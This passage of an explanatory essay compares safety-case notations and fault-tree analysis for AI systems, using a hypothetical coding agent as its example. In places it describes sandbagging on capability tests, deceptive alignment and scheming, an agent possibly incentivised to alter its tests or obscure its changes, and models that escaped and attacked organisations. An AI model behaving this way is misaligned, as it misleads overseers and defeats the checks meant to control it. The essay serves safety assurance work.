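The strategy covers only the hazards in the hazard log, which sits in a context node, C3. If nobody has thought of the agent copying customer data into a test file that outsiders can read, the strategy produces no goal for that hazard, and the diagram still follows every rule of the notation. The company cannot attach evidence to C3 either, because "supported by" arrows can start only from goals and strategies. In a similar example, SCSC adds an assumption that all credible hazards have been identified. This lets readers see what the argument depends on, but an assumption cannot have evidence under it.

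To argue that the log is complete, the company has to state this as a goal and put evidence beneath it. GSN also has an extension for this purpose, the assurance claim point, which is a black square that refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting one part of the diagram. Hawkins recommends keeping such arguments separate, because mixing them in tends to produce a long, rambling case in which readers lose track of how the system controls its hazards.

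SCSC says that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. It hopes readers will find an argument easier to challenge when they can see its structure.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Several AI safety cases use a related notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE rather than GSN because it is simpler for newcomers. Basic CAE diagrams have three kinds of node, and an argument node connects each claim to the sub-claims beneath it.

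In the template, most argument nodes use either decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, such as replacing a claim about a model's skill at real hacking with one about its score on a hacking test. The author can attach a side-claim stating what the step depends on, which is that the parts cover the whole for a decomposition, or that the test represents the real task for a substitution.

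In the coding agent's structure, the step from G5 to the checker's test report hides the fact that the checker was tested on planted faults rather than on the faults the agent really makes. In CAE, the company could add the side-claim "the planted faults resemble the agent's own" and put evidence under it. A GSN author could write the same sentence as an assumption, but would have to turn it into a goal before supporting it with evidence.

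### The inability argument

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It sets out an inability argument, which is an argument that a model cannot cause a certain harm, in this case a cyberattack, even without safeguards.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. The template divides this into a claim about conventional attacks and a claim about novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model would not raise this person to the skill level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

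Nobody can test that on real infrastructure, so the template uses capture-the-flag exercises instead, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The claim is now about scores, and the template adds further claims that the exercises are good stand-ins, that the pass mark matches an apprentice's real ability, and that the testers brought out everything the model can do. Testers may miss some of the model's abilities because they didn't try hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

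Breaking the claim down this far makes some weak points easy to find. For example, the developer needs to know how apprentices score to set the pass mark, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would. The side-claims about completeness are harder to check. The claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks is true by definition. But the template also assumes, without evidence, that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score, which could well be false. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. They also treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities.

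The template dates from 2024, before OpenAI's escaped models attacked other organisations. An inability argument stops working once a model gains the ability. Developers then need a different kind of argument, for example that safeguards will stop the harm or that the model will reliably choose not to cause it. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, lists sixteen arguments that developers could use as building blocks. It rates each on how soon someone could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems, and no argument gets the top rating on all three.

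*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also offers reusable templates, and it sorts claims by their basis. Some claims are that the system is safe outright, others that it is safe only under stated constraints, and others that it is safe because its capabilities are limited. The coding agent's top claim is a constrained one, because it holds only while the checker and reviewers do their work.

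### Starting from the whole system

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) criticise frontier safety cases for examining a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. They point out that a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does harm only if a person has the motive and resources to use that help. Their alternative, BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded), is a large GSN template made of modules, which are boxes that each contain an argument.

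The top module covers ethics, and includes the claim that benefits and risks are distributed fairly among the people affected. The modules beneath it cover the safety of each system in its setting, which includes its human operators. The last modules cover the AI models inside those systems. An assurance claim point on the list of hazardous scenarios links to an argument about how people drew up and reviewed the list.

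One example is a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. The engineers identified two hazards. The emergency services could miss a real fire, or they could be sent to one that does not exist. The engineers therefore required the service to identify 95 percent of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument picks up in the area, locate each to within 200 metres, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The engineers who test the network then know what results they need and which hazard each result addresses.

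Before testing the checker, the coding company could likewise work out how many record-deleting changes the checker can miss without making G2 false, and replace "nearly all" in G5 with that number. It would still have to find out whether the checker and the reviewers miss the same changes. Such numbers are harder to derive for general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

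### What developers do in 2026

Frontier developers have adopted the idea of a safety argument more readily than the notations. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. The company promised to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for the contents, redaction and external review of Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses catastrophic risk by considering its models' capabilities together with its safeguards. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

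The numbered claims in Anthropic's reports give readers some of what a goal structure would provide. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as a distant aim.

A company that buys its coding agent also needs claims in its safety case about the model inside the agent, but most of the evidence for those claims is available only to the model's developer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own, but that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available. The closest example they found was Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case about scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims.

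They used it to develop a CAE case for a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier coding agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Their main concern is that AI can now generate a safety case that looks coherent but that no human understands, so they asked the decision-maker to show that they understood the argument by explaining and challenging it. Working through the method led the team to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. However, the team played the roles itself and has not yet tried its comprehension tests on anyone.

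### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. They argue that the success of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power is no reason to use them for AI if AI researchers leave out the techniques that made them useful in those industries. One of the three, Ibrahim Habli, contributed to the GSN standard and is also the first author of the BIG argument.

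Feakins and colleagues object that the cyber template gives evidence where it should give an argument. One of their examples is claim C2.2, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Three items of evidence support it directly: monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the system offline quickly.

GSN allows a goal to rest directly on evidence, and every branch of the diagram that Feakins and colleagues drew themselves ends that way. But the evidence given for C2.2 does not directly support it. All three items concern what the developer will do once a novel attack appears, and none gives a reason to expect that there won't be one. At best they support a weaker claim, that novel attacks will not do much damage. Even that needs further sub-claims, such as "we will notice an attack in time" and "taking the model offline will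 stop it". Stating the second makes it easy to see that it fails for a model whose weights are free to download. Goemans and colleagues know about this problem, but they record it as a doubt attached to the claim and leave it unresolved.

The other main objection is that AI safety cases start too late. Many rest on tests that found nothing wrong with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also object to writing a separate case for one stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at different stages affect one another. They disagree with a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. In their view, the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it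 needs a safe organisation around it.

The goal structure for the coding agent begins with a finished agent and two checks. It omits the company's decision to reward the agent for passing tests, which may have given the agent an incentive to alter them. A board that read the whole structure and all three reports might never ask how the company trained the agent. The company could add a goal such as "training did not reward the agent for defeating its checks", but it would need training records to support that goal.

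Feakins and colleagues illustrate what they want with their own GSN template. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated operational context. The strategy is to argue over a list of hazardous events, and an assurance claim point refers to the reasons for trusting the list. They develop two of these events. In the first, the model gives out information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the second, deceptive alignment, the model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. Under each event, separate goals cover controls during development, at deployment and after deployment.

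For CBRN, the controls include filtering the training data, further training against harmful output, written rules for the model, checks on who is using it, and monitoring. For deceptive alignment, the controls are training to make the model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reaches its answers, inspecting its internals for signs of evaluation awareness, and monitoring for unfaithful reasoning. The evidence nodes contain placeholders for results, such as an "X%" increase in faithful reasoning.

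The template covers more of a model's life, and a reviewer would notice if a developer left the training goals empty. But it doesn't specify how large X must be for the risk to count as sufficiently controlled. A developer who inspects a model's internals learns something about the risk but doesn't reduce it unless somebody acts on the result. Some steps from evidence to claim are therefore still about as large as the one in C2.2. Feakins and colleagues offer the template as a basic illustration that they intend to build on.

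### The case for a loose sketch

In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because too many scientific questions were open. Its researchers would instead write sketches, guessing the results of future experiments where they had to. AISI argued that a detailed sketch of one part of a case is easier to check for flaws than a high-level argument about the whole. A sketch also shows which experiments the argument needs, so researchers can start them before the dangerous models exist.

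AISI was unsure how much structure a safety case for AI should have. It liked that GSN and CAE can handle incomplete arguments, but expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the notation. Buhl and colleagues later wrote that researchers still did not know how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. They also say they do not claim their earlier inability sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

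This is a reasonable answer to some of the critique. A published template cannot include details of how a particular company trained a particular model, and developers already relied on capability tests before anyone drew the argument that links those tests to safety. Goemans and colleagues say they are making this existing argument explicit, which lets people find the exact points on which they disagree, as Feakins and colleagues did with C2.2.

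Even a template that is only a sketch should include a goal about training. Marking that goal as undeveloped takes almost no effort and shows developers where evidence is needed. Goemans and colleagues chose to address only deployment decisions, though they acknowledge that earlier decisions matter too. A developer who fills in their template without adding anything would produce a case with the gap that Feakins and colleagues describe.

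Some alignment researchers would rather not have safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written afterwards to confirm a decision. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to what Greenblatt wants.

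### Would formal logic supply the missing steps?

Some computer scientists have proposed translating safety arguments into symbolic logic so that software can check them. This appears to address the central weakness of GSN, which is that an author can draw arrows to assert that sub-claims are enough to support a claim without saying why. A proof checker rejects a conclusion unless the author writes down a rule that leads to it.

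Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* reviewed twenty papers that proposed formalising assurance arguments to some degree, the latest from 2014. Some would formalise only the drawing rules, such as which elements an arrow may connect, while eleven would express at least part of the argument's content in logic. None offered substantial evidence that formalising helped. Even formalising the drawing rules can go wrong. One pair of papers encoded a rule against connections between goals, which GSN explicitly allows.

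Graydon's main point is that a proof checker examines only the form of an argument, not the meaning of its symbols. His example has two premises: Desert Bank is a bank, and banks are adjacent to rivers. From these, the software derives that Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The logic is valid, but a human reader can see that "bank" means something different in each premise.

For the coding agent, the company would have to write a rule like this one:

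```
checker_catches_nearly_all AND reviewers_catch_nearly_all
    IMPLIES deletion_risk_acceptable
```

The checker would accept the proof, but the rule is false if the checker and the reviewers miss the same changes, and no software can detect that from the symbols. The hazard log has a similar problem. In a typical safety argument, the premises are that people looked for hazards properly and that every hazard they found is under control, and the conclusion is that all hazards are under control. That conclusion is only probable, since they may have missed a hazard. The author can make it follow with certainty by changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified", but as Graydon says, this only moves the uncertainty into the premise.

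Having to write the rule can still help, because a reviewer who reads it may ask about shared misses, which two arrows might not prompt them to do. John Rushby, who wrote three of the papers in the survey, adds that if software checks the logic, human experts have more time for the parts that need judgment. He also suggests that reviewers could delete an assumption and see which conclusions fail. He presents these benefits as hypotheses for experiments to test.

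Fewer people can read a formal version of the argument, because many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who use safety cases never learned symbolic logic. Graydon proposes measuring how much more slowly such readers work through one, how much less they understand, and whether software finds errors that human reviewers miss. Until someone shows a benefit, it seems better to state the missing rule as a side-claim in plain English. For example, a board member can question the claim "The checker and the reviewers do not usually miss the same changes", and an engineer can test it.

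## How safety-case diagrams handle doubt

A board member can question a side-claim only if someone thought to write it down. In basic GSN, the author starts from the claim that the system is safe and adds reasons to believe it. Critics say this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest.

### The charge and the Nimrod

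Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins describes her as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. The argument is about engineers' goals. A team that has to show that the coding agent is safe will probably test whether the checker catches the faults it was built to catch, but the same team might spend the week trying to get a harmful change past the checker if it had to show that the agent is unsafe.

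In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, a former North Sea oil and gas regulator, accepts Leveson's point about bias but says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. He argues that she pays too little attention to the regulator's role, and objects that she gives no source for her statement that some industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list doubts that safety cases create any special bias, because some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both safety-case rules and ordinary aviation certification.

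The best-known safety case failure involved the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230, and the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and he returned to its findings in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The fire risk dated from design decisions made decades earlier and should have been addressed in the safety case. But about 40 percent of the risks in the safety case, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed.

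The Nimrod review, as quoted by the defence news site Bruxelles2 (2009), blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

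Haddon-Cave's remark about oversized GSN charts comes from his list of a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. It concerns outsourcing, in which consultants who might never have seen the aircraft or vehicle charged large sums for heaps of paperwork produced in back offices, including "outsized" GSN charts. In the speech he also warned that a GSN argument can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its top goal is that the system is safe, and that it can become too complex. He had seen drawings that were yards long. He also passed on a warning from Tim Kelly, a GSN specialist at York, that elaborate diagrams can make both the people who draw them and the people who view them overconfident.

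Most of what went wrong with the Nimrod was the fault of people rather than GSN. The notation did not cause anyone to exclude the maintainers or to accept a case with so many open risks, and its hollow diamond lets an author mark a branch as unfinished. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had found similar faults in railway safety cases, including audits that followed paper trails and too much reliance on outside experts, and such faults can occur without a diagram.

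Basic GSN is at fault in a narrower way, because it has no symbol for a doubt. A maintainer who worried about fuel near the hot pipes could have drawn the goal "the risk of fire is acceptable" and left it undeveloped, but could not have drawn the reason for thinking it false.

Some proposed remedies need no new symbols. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases". Kelly and John McDermid advised authors to argue that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe, and to say where more work is needed. Hawkins also expects a better process to help more than new notations would.

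*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation changes the arguments people write, but the abstract does not give the design, participants or result. Chris Hobbs, who worked at the software company BlackBerry QNX, later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. This is weak support for blaming the notation, because it is one line from the experimenter himself in a paper recommending a different method.

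### Arguing by eliminating doubts

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University developed a different method, called eliminative argumentation. A safety-case author still writes a claim, but then lists every reason to doubt it. These reasons are called defeaters, and the author tries to eliminate each one with evidence, a further argument or a change to the system. New evidence can raise new defeaters, which the author handles in the same way. Any that remain stay in the case as open doubts.

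*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of doubt. The examples that follow show one of each in the coding agent's goal structure. G2 is the claim that the risk of a change deleting customer records is acceptable. It rests on G5, the claim that the checker catches nearly all such changes, and G6, the same claim about the reviewers.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example | How the company could eliminate it |
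|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | G5 is false, because the checker overlooks scripts that delete records days later | Improve the checker, then test it on scripts of this kind |
| Undermining | The evidence | The checker's test report counts a fault as caught if the checker flagged anything in the same file | Recount, accepting only warnings about the fault itself |
| Undercutting | The step from the support to the claim | G5 and G6 may both be true, but the reviewers miss the same changes as the checker | Give the reviewers the planted faults that the checker missed |

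Suppose the company plants 400 record-deleting changes and the checker misses 20. The reviewers get those 20, each with the checker's clean report attached. If they catch 19, one change in 400 gets past both checks, which is the rate we would expect if the checker and the reviewers missed changes independently. If they catch only five, 15 get through, or about one in 27. The defeater then stands, and the company has to change its checks or give up G2. Even the good result leaves some doubt, since reviewers who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than usual.

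Like the hazard log, the list of doubts may be incomplete. If nobody at the company has thought of delayed scripts, the first row of the table will be missing.

### Six certifications and then twenty problems

QNX sells an operating system for safety-critical products. It prepared a safety case for the system six times between 2010 and 2016, and each time it wrote the argument in two forms. It wrote a GSN version because outside auditors expected one, and built a Bayesian belief network to convince its own safety engineers. This kind of diagram is used to calculate the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of the things it depends on. The auditors were satisfied every time, and from 2013 the certificates included the most demanding level of the safety standard for road vehicles.

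For the 2018 certification, QNX kept GSN but used it for eliminative argumentation. The engineers found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed, some in the company's procedures and some in the product's design and code. They fixed the trivial ones immediately. For problems that would take longer to fix, QNX sent its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, thirteen concession requests. In a concession request, a company admits that it does not fully meet a paragraph of the standard and sets out a plan to meet it.

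Hobbs describes three of the problems. The first concerned static analysis, in which a tool looks for faults in code without running it. Programmers had to publish the tool's results whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, the safety engineers had asked whether people followed this rule, and both the programmers and a check of randomly chosen reviews indicated that they did. This time the engineers asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when people hadn't followed it. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent a change back for revision, the new version did not always come with new results. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

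The second problem was that QNX did not always send customers its list of safety-related bugs on schedule. The third was in fault injection testing, where engineers deliberately corrupt the running system to see how it responds. They could not eliminate the doubt that their artificial errors might differ from the random errors in real use, so they began making the tests more realistic.

This is a company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. Engineers trying a new method may have searched harder than engineers preparing their seventh routine case. Hobbs says ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes, although they had not. He does not say how dangerous the problems were. Most of the doubts the engineers raised proved unfounded.

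QNX also changed the question it asked its staff while keeping most of the diagram, and Hobbs gives the new question much of the credit. Earlier experience at QNX supports this view. Its engineers had been able to express doubt as probabilities in Bayesian networks since 2010, and the problems still went unnoticed. A list of hostile questions with no diagram might have worked just as well, but QNX did not try that.

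The example company could easily copy the question. Its reviewers would probably say yes if a manager asked whether they read every change properly, but they might answer differently if asked when they had last approved a change they did not understand. The second question would also test for a failure the goal structure leaves out, in which an agent has learned to get changes accepted by making them hard to follow.

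### Symbols for a challenge

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) added an extension that gives GSN its own symbols for doubt. A "challenges" relationship runs from a goal or solution to any element or arrow it disputes, including another challenge. A cross marks anything a challenge has defeated. If a later challenge defeats the first, the cross on the first challenge's target is removed.

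The extension has a rule for doubts about whether several goals together are enough. The author cannot challenge one of several arrows under a goal, because GSN treats the step from all of them as indivisible. To record the doubt about shared misses, the company would have to insert a strategy between G2 and its two supporting goals, and challenge the strategy:

```
G2  The risk of a change deleting customer records is acceptable
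 |
S2  Argue over the two checks  [X]  <--challenges--  CG1  The reviewers miss the
 |                                                        same changes as the checker
 +-- G5  The checker catches nearly all such changes         |
 |                                                           +-- CSn1  Results of the
 +-- G6  Reviewers catch nearly all such changes                       overlap trial
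```

SCSC leaves it to experts to judge whether the cross on S2 means that G2 is false, and suggests that authors record their reasons in the accompanying text. In one of its examples, a defeated goal weakens the claim above it without defeating it, because two other goals still support that claim. In another, experts still consider a goal true although its supporting argument has failed, so the author has to find new support for it. A board member who sees a cross therefore needs to read the text as well.

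SCSC recommends that all authors question their arguments but doesn't require them to draw the questions. A GSN diagram with no challenges may mean that the author found none, resolved and removed them all, or never looked. Terms such as "undercutting" can also confuse readers. Hobbs uses it for a doubt that attacks the step from evidence to claim, while SCSC's guidance on the extension uses it for a challenge that comes directly from a piece of evidence, whatever it attacks. SCSC acknowledges that another part of its standard uses these terms differently.

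Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters a regular part of the work, like hazard analysis. The author must show that each possible defeater is mistaken, or change the system or the argument to deal with it. The author can also write a countercase, a full argument for the opposite of the top claim. A countercase for the coding agent would argue that "the coding agent is not acceptably safe to use on this code base", and its writer would have the incentive that Leveson finds missing from an ordinary safety case.

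A symbol in a diagram has little room to record the history of a doubt. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a separate record for each defeater and warn that putting all the details in the diagram soon makes it unreadable. They derived 16 criteria from 46 papers and their own experience. Their card has fields for what the defeater attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team is dealing with it.

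One of their cards concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the sensors making up for each other's errors. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies the errors they share. A similar card for the coding agent's undercutting defeater would include the assumption that the two checks fail independently. It would also list events that should reopen the question, such as a decision to run the agent and the checker on the same language model.

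Gohar and colleagues complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and they hope the fields will make authors explain how the failure would happen. They have applied the cards to two case studies but have not yet studied how other people use them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author fills a case with minor doubts that are easy to answer and omits the serious ones. An author under pressure to launch could also do this with eliminative argumentation or GSN's challenges.

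### Putting numbers on confidence

Once the doubts are recorded, somebody has to judge how much they matter. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) adds two numbers to each piece of evidence, one for how confident the safety case's author is in the evidence and one for how strongly it would support the claim if it were sound.

Their example is a claim that an algorithm is correct. The authors are 90 percent confident in some test results, but give them a strength of only 17 percent because no amount of testing could cover every case. They are 50 percent confident in a formal proof that no expert has checked yet, but it would settle the matter if correct, so its strength is 100 percent. Either piece could support the claim alone, so the formula multiplies together the chances that each fails to do so. If nothing else supports the claim,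 this gives:

```
confidence = 1 - (1 - 0.90 x 0.17) x (1 - 0.50 x 1.00)
           = 1 - 0.847 x 0.50
           = 0.58 (rounded)
```

Raising confidence in the tests to 100 percent would bring the total to only 0.59. If an expert checked the proof and confidence in it rose to 90 percent, the total would be 0.92, so the team should get the proof checked.

A second formula covers claims that need all their supports. With full-strength links, it multiplies the confidence in each support and then reduces the result by a "leakage", the chance that the claim is false even if every support is true. If the company is 90 percent confident in each of G5 and G6 and sets the leakage at zero, its confidence in G2 is 81 percent. If it sees an even chance that shared misses make G2 false, the leakage is 0.5 and the result is about 41 percent. The leakage can therefore account for the undercutting doubt,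 but an analyst who hasn't thought of that doubt will set it at zero.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods of this general kind. Most inventors had offered a single example in which their method gave a plausible result, and only two of the methods had been assessed empirically. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then looked for similar cases in which the method gave an implausible answer, and found them for nine of the twelve.

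A weighted average shows how this can happen. In one of the nine methods, the analyst rates each source of doubt on a five-point scale from Very Low to Very High confidence. In the inventors' software example, confidence in the computation is the weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof. Suppose the weights are equal, and the analyst rates the specification Very High and the proof Very Low because someone has found a serious error in the proof. The average is in the middle of the scale, although the proof no longer gives any reason to believe the computation is correct.

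Averaging over a long list hides a low rating even more. Suppose the coding agent's hazard log has ten hazards, nine rated 5 and one rated 1 because nothing stops the agent from taking the service offline. The average is 4.6 out of 5, and a board that saw only this number would probably approve the launch.

A method with a counterexample may still do better on average than unaided judgement, but Graydon and Holloway say that showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies. They found no counterexample for three methods, including an earlier one by Hobbs and a colleague that used formulas like the two above. That method had no empirical assessment either.

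In Assurance 2.0, the safety case's author calculates probabilities only after judging that the argument is logically sound. A case with an uncontrolled hazard would fail at that stage and get no number, but only if someone had noticed the hazard. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a new way to calculate these probabilities, which they describe as simple, systematic and sound.

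Confidence can also be argued in words, in separate arguments like those that GSN's assurance claim points refer to. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues including Graydon, recommends these. In SCSC's insulin pump example, the design document might no longer be accurate because a patient has altered the pump. Whoever writes the argument looks for evidence that patients do this, then considers how much it would matter. In the example, there are no reports of tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably detect it. A reader can dispute either statement more easily than a score of 4.6.

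Numerical confidence levels may be more useful for finding weak points than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna treat theirs as rough starting points and look at how much the total changes when one of them falls. They began this work after a real safety case turned out to rely on test equipment that was out of calibration. The fault affected evidence in many branches, but a tree has no lines between branches to show this. They therefore labelled each piece of evidence with details such as who produced and approved it and what equipment they used.

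They tried the method on a safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. Their program detected that a reviewer had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and when the program treated all her approvals as doubtful, confidence in the top claim fell by about 68 percent. The example company could label its evidence in the same way. If one language model had graded both the checker's test and the security test, the labels would link G2 and G3, which the goal structure connects only at the top-level strategy.

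## How fault trees combine failures

A fault tree for the coding agent starts with a damaging change already in production, whereas the goal structure starts with the claim that the agent is acceptably safe. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of a ballistic missile. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

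### Events, gates and cut sets

The top event is the failure under study. Basic events, at the bottom of the tree, are failures that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the two. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, also describe voting gates, whose output occurs if at least a set number of inputs do. For example, if three people reviewed each change and the majority decided, a damaging change would pass whenever at least two of them missed it.

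The simplest tree for the coding agent has one AND gate:

```
          A damaging change reaches production
                           |
                          AND
          +----------------+----------------+
          |                |                |
    W: the agent     C: the checker   R: the reviewer
    writes it        misses it        misses it
```

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. This tree has one minimal cut set, {W, C, R}.

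Now suppose the company lets engineers mark a change as urgent, which sends it to production without either check. A damaging change then reaches production if the agent writes it AND it gets past the checks, and it gets past the checks if an engineer marks it urgent (U) OR both checks miss it. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst starts at the top and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay together on one row, while those of an OR gate go on separate rows:

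```
Replace the top AND gate:     W, gets past the checks

Replace the OR gate:          W, U
                              W, both checks miss it

Replace the lower AND gate:   W, U
                              W, C, R
```

Finally, the analyst deletes any row that contains the whole of another row. Neither row does here, so this tree has two minimal cut sets. {W, U} looks more worrying at first, because only two things have to go wrong. Touzet and colleagues suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which parts of an AI risk scenario to quantify and fix first. Software finds the cut sets of larger trees. The number of cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of basic events, so analysts often look only for the small ones.

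### From cut sets to probabilities

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives these formulas for two events, A and B:

```
AND:  P(A and B) = P(A) x P(B given A)
                 = P(A) x P(B)                    if independent

OR:   P(A or B)  = P(A) + P(B) - P(A and B)
                 = 1 - (1 - P(A)) x (1 - P(B))    if independent
```

P(B given A) is the probability of B if A has occurred. A and B are independent if A does not change the probability of B.

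If all the basic events are independent, the probability of a minimal cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. To calculate the top event's exact probability, analysts add up the cut sets' probabilities and then correct for the chance that several occur at once, which is slow for a large tree. The usual shortcut, the rare-event approximation, skips this correction. It never underestimates the probability, and it is accurate when failures are rare but poor when they are common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1. The approximation gives the top event a probability of 1, but the true probability is 0.65.

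Jahanian works through an industrial shutdown system with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. It has seven minimal cut sets, and the failure of both valves accounts for about 95 percent of the total probability of system failure. Each valve is out of action about 0.66 percent of the time, and squaring that gives 0.0043 percent for both at once. Squaring assumes that the valves fail independently, but they are identical, so one cause could disable both. If the second valve were out of action 10 percent of the time that the first was, the figure for both would be about 15 times as high.

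### Two checks that miss the same changes

The coding agent's checks raise the same problem. The following numbers are invented. The agent writes a damaging change once in 1,000 changes, the checker misses one damaging change in ten, and so does the reviewer. If these events are independent:

```
0.001 x 0.1 x 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000
```

A company that makes 20,000 changes a year would expect a damaging one to reach production about once every five years.

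The last 0.1 in that calculation is the reviewer's miss rate for all damaging changes. The AND formula calls for something else, the miss rate for damaging changes that the checker has already missed. Suppose the reviewer misses half of those, perhaps because the same kinds of fault are hard for both to see:

```
0.001 x 0.1 x 0.5 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000
```

The company should now expect a damaging change in production every year. The risk is five times higher, although the tree's gate, basic events and minimal cut set have not changed.

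An overlap trial like the one for G5 and G6 would reveal the difference. Testing each check separately would not, because a reviewer who misses half of what the checker missed and about 5.6 percent of what it caught still misses one in ten overall.

Suppose the company runs one and discovers that neither check can recognise a script that deletes records days after it is installed. The analyst can now draw the common cause. Ruijters and Stoelinga's procedure is to add it as a new basic event, then replace each event it affects with an OR gate that joins the common cause to the separate failure:

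```
          A damaging change reaches production
                           |
                          AND
     +---------------------+---------------------+
     |                     |                     |
     W              Checker misses it    Reviewer misses it
                           |                     |
                           OR                    OR
                       +---+---+             +---+---+
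                       |       |             |       |
                       C*      D             R*      D

D:   the damage is delayed, so neither check recognises it
C*:  the checker misses the change for some other reason
R*:  the reviewer misses the change for some other reason
```

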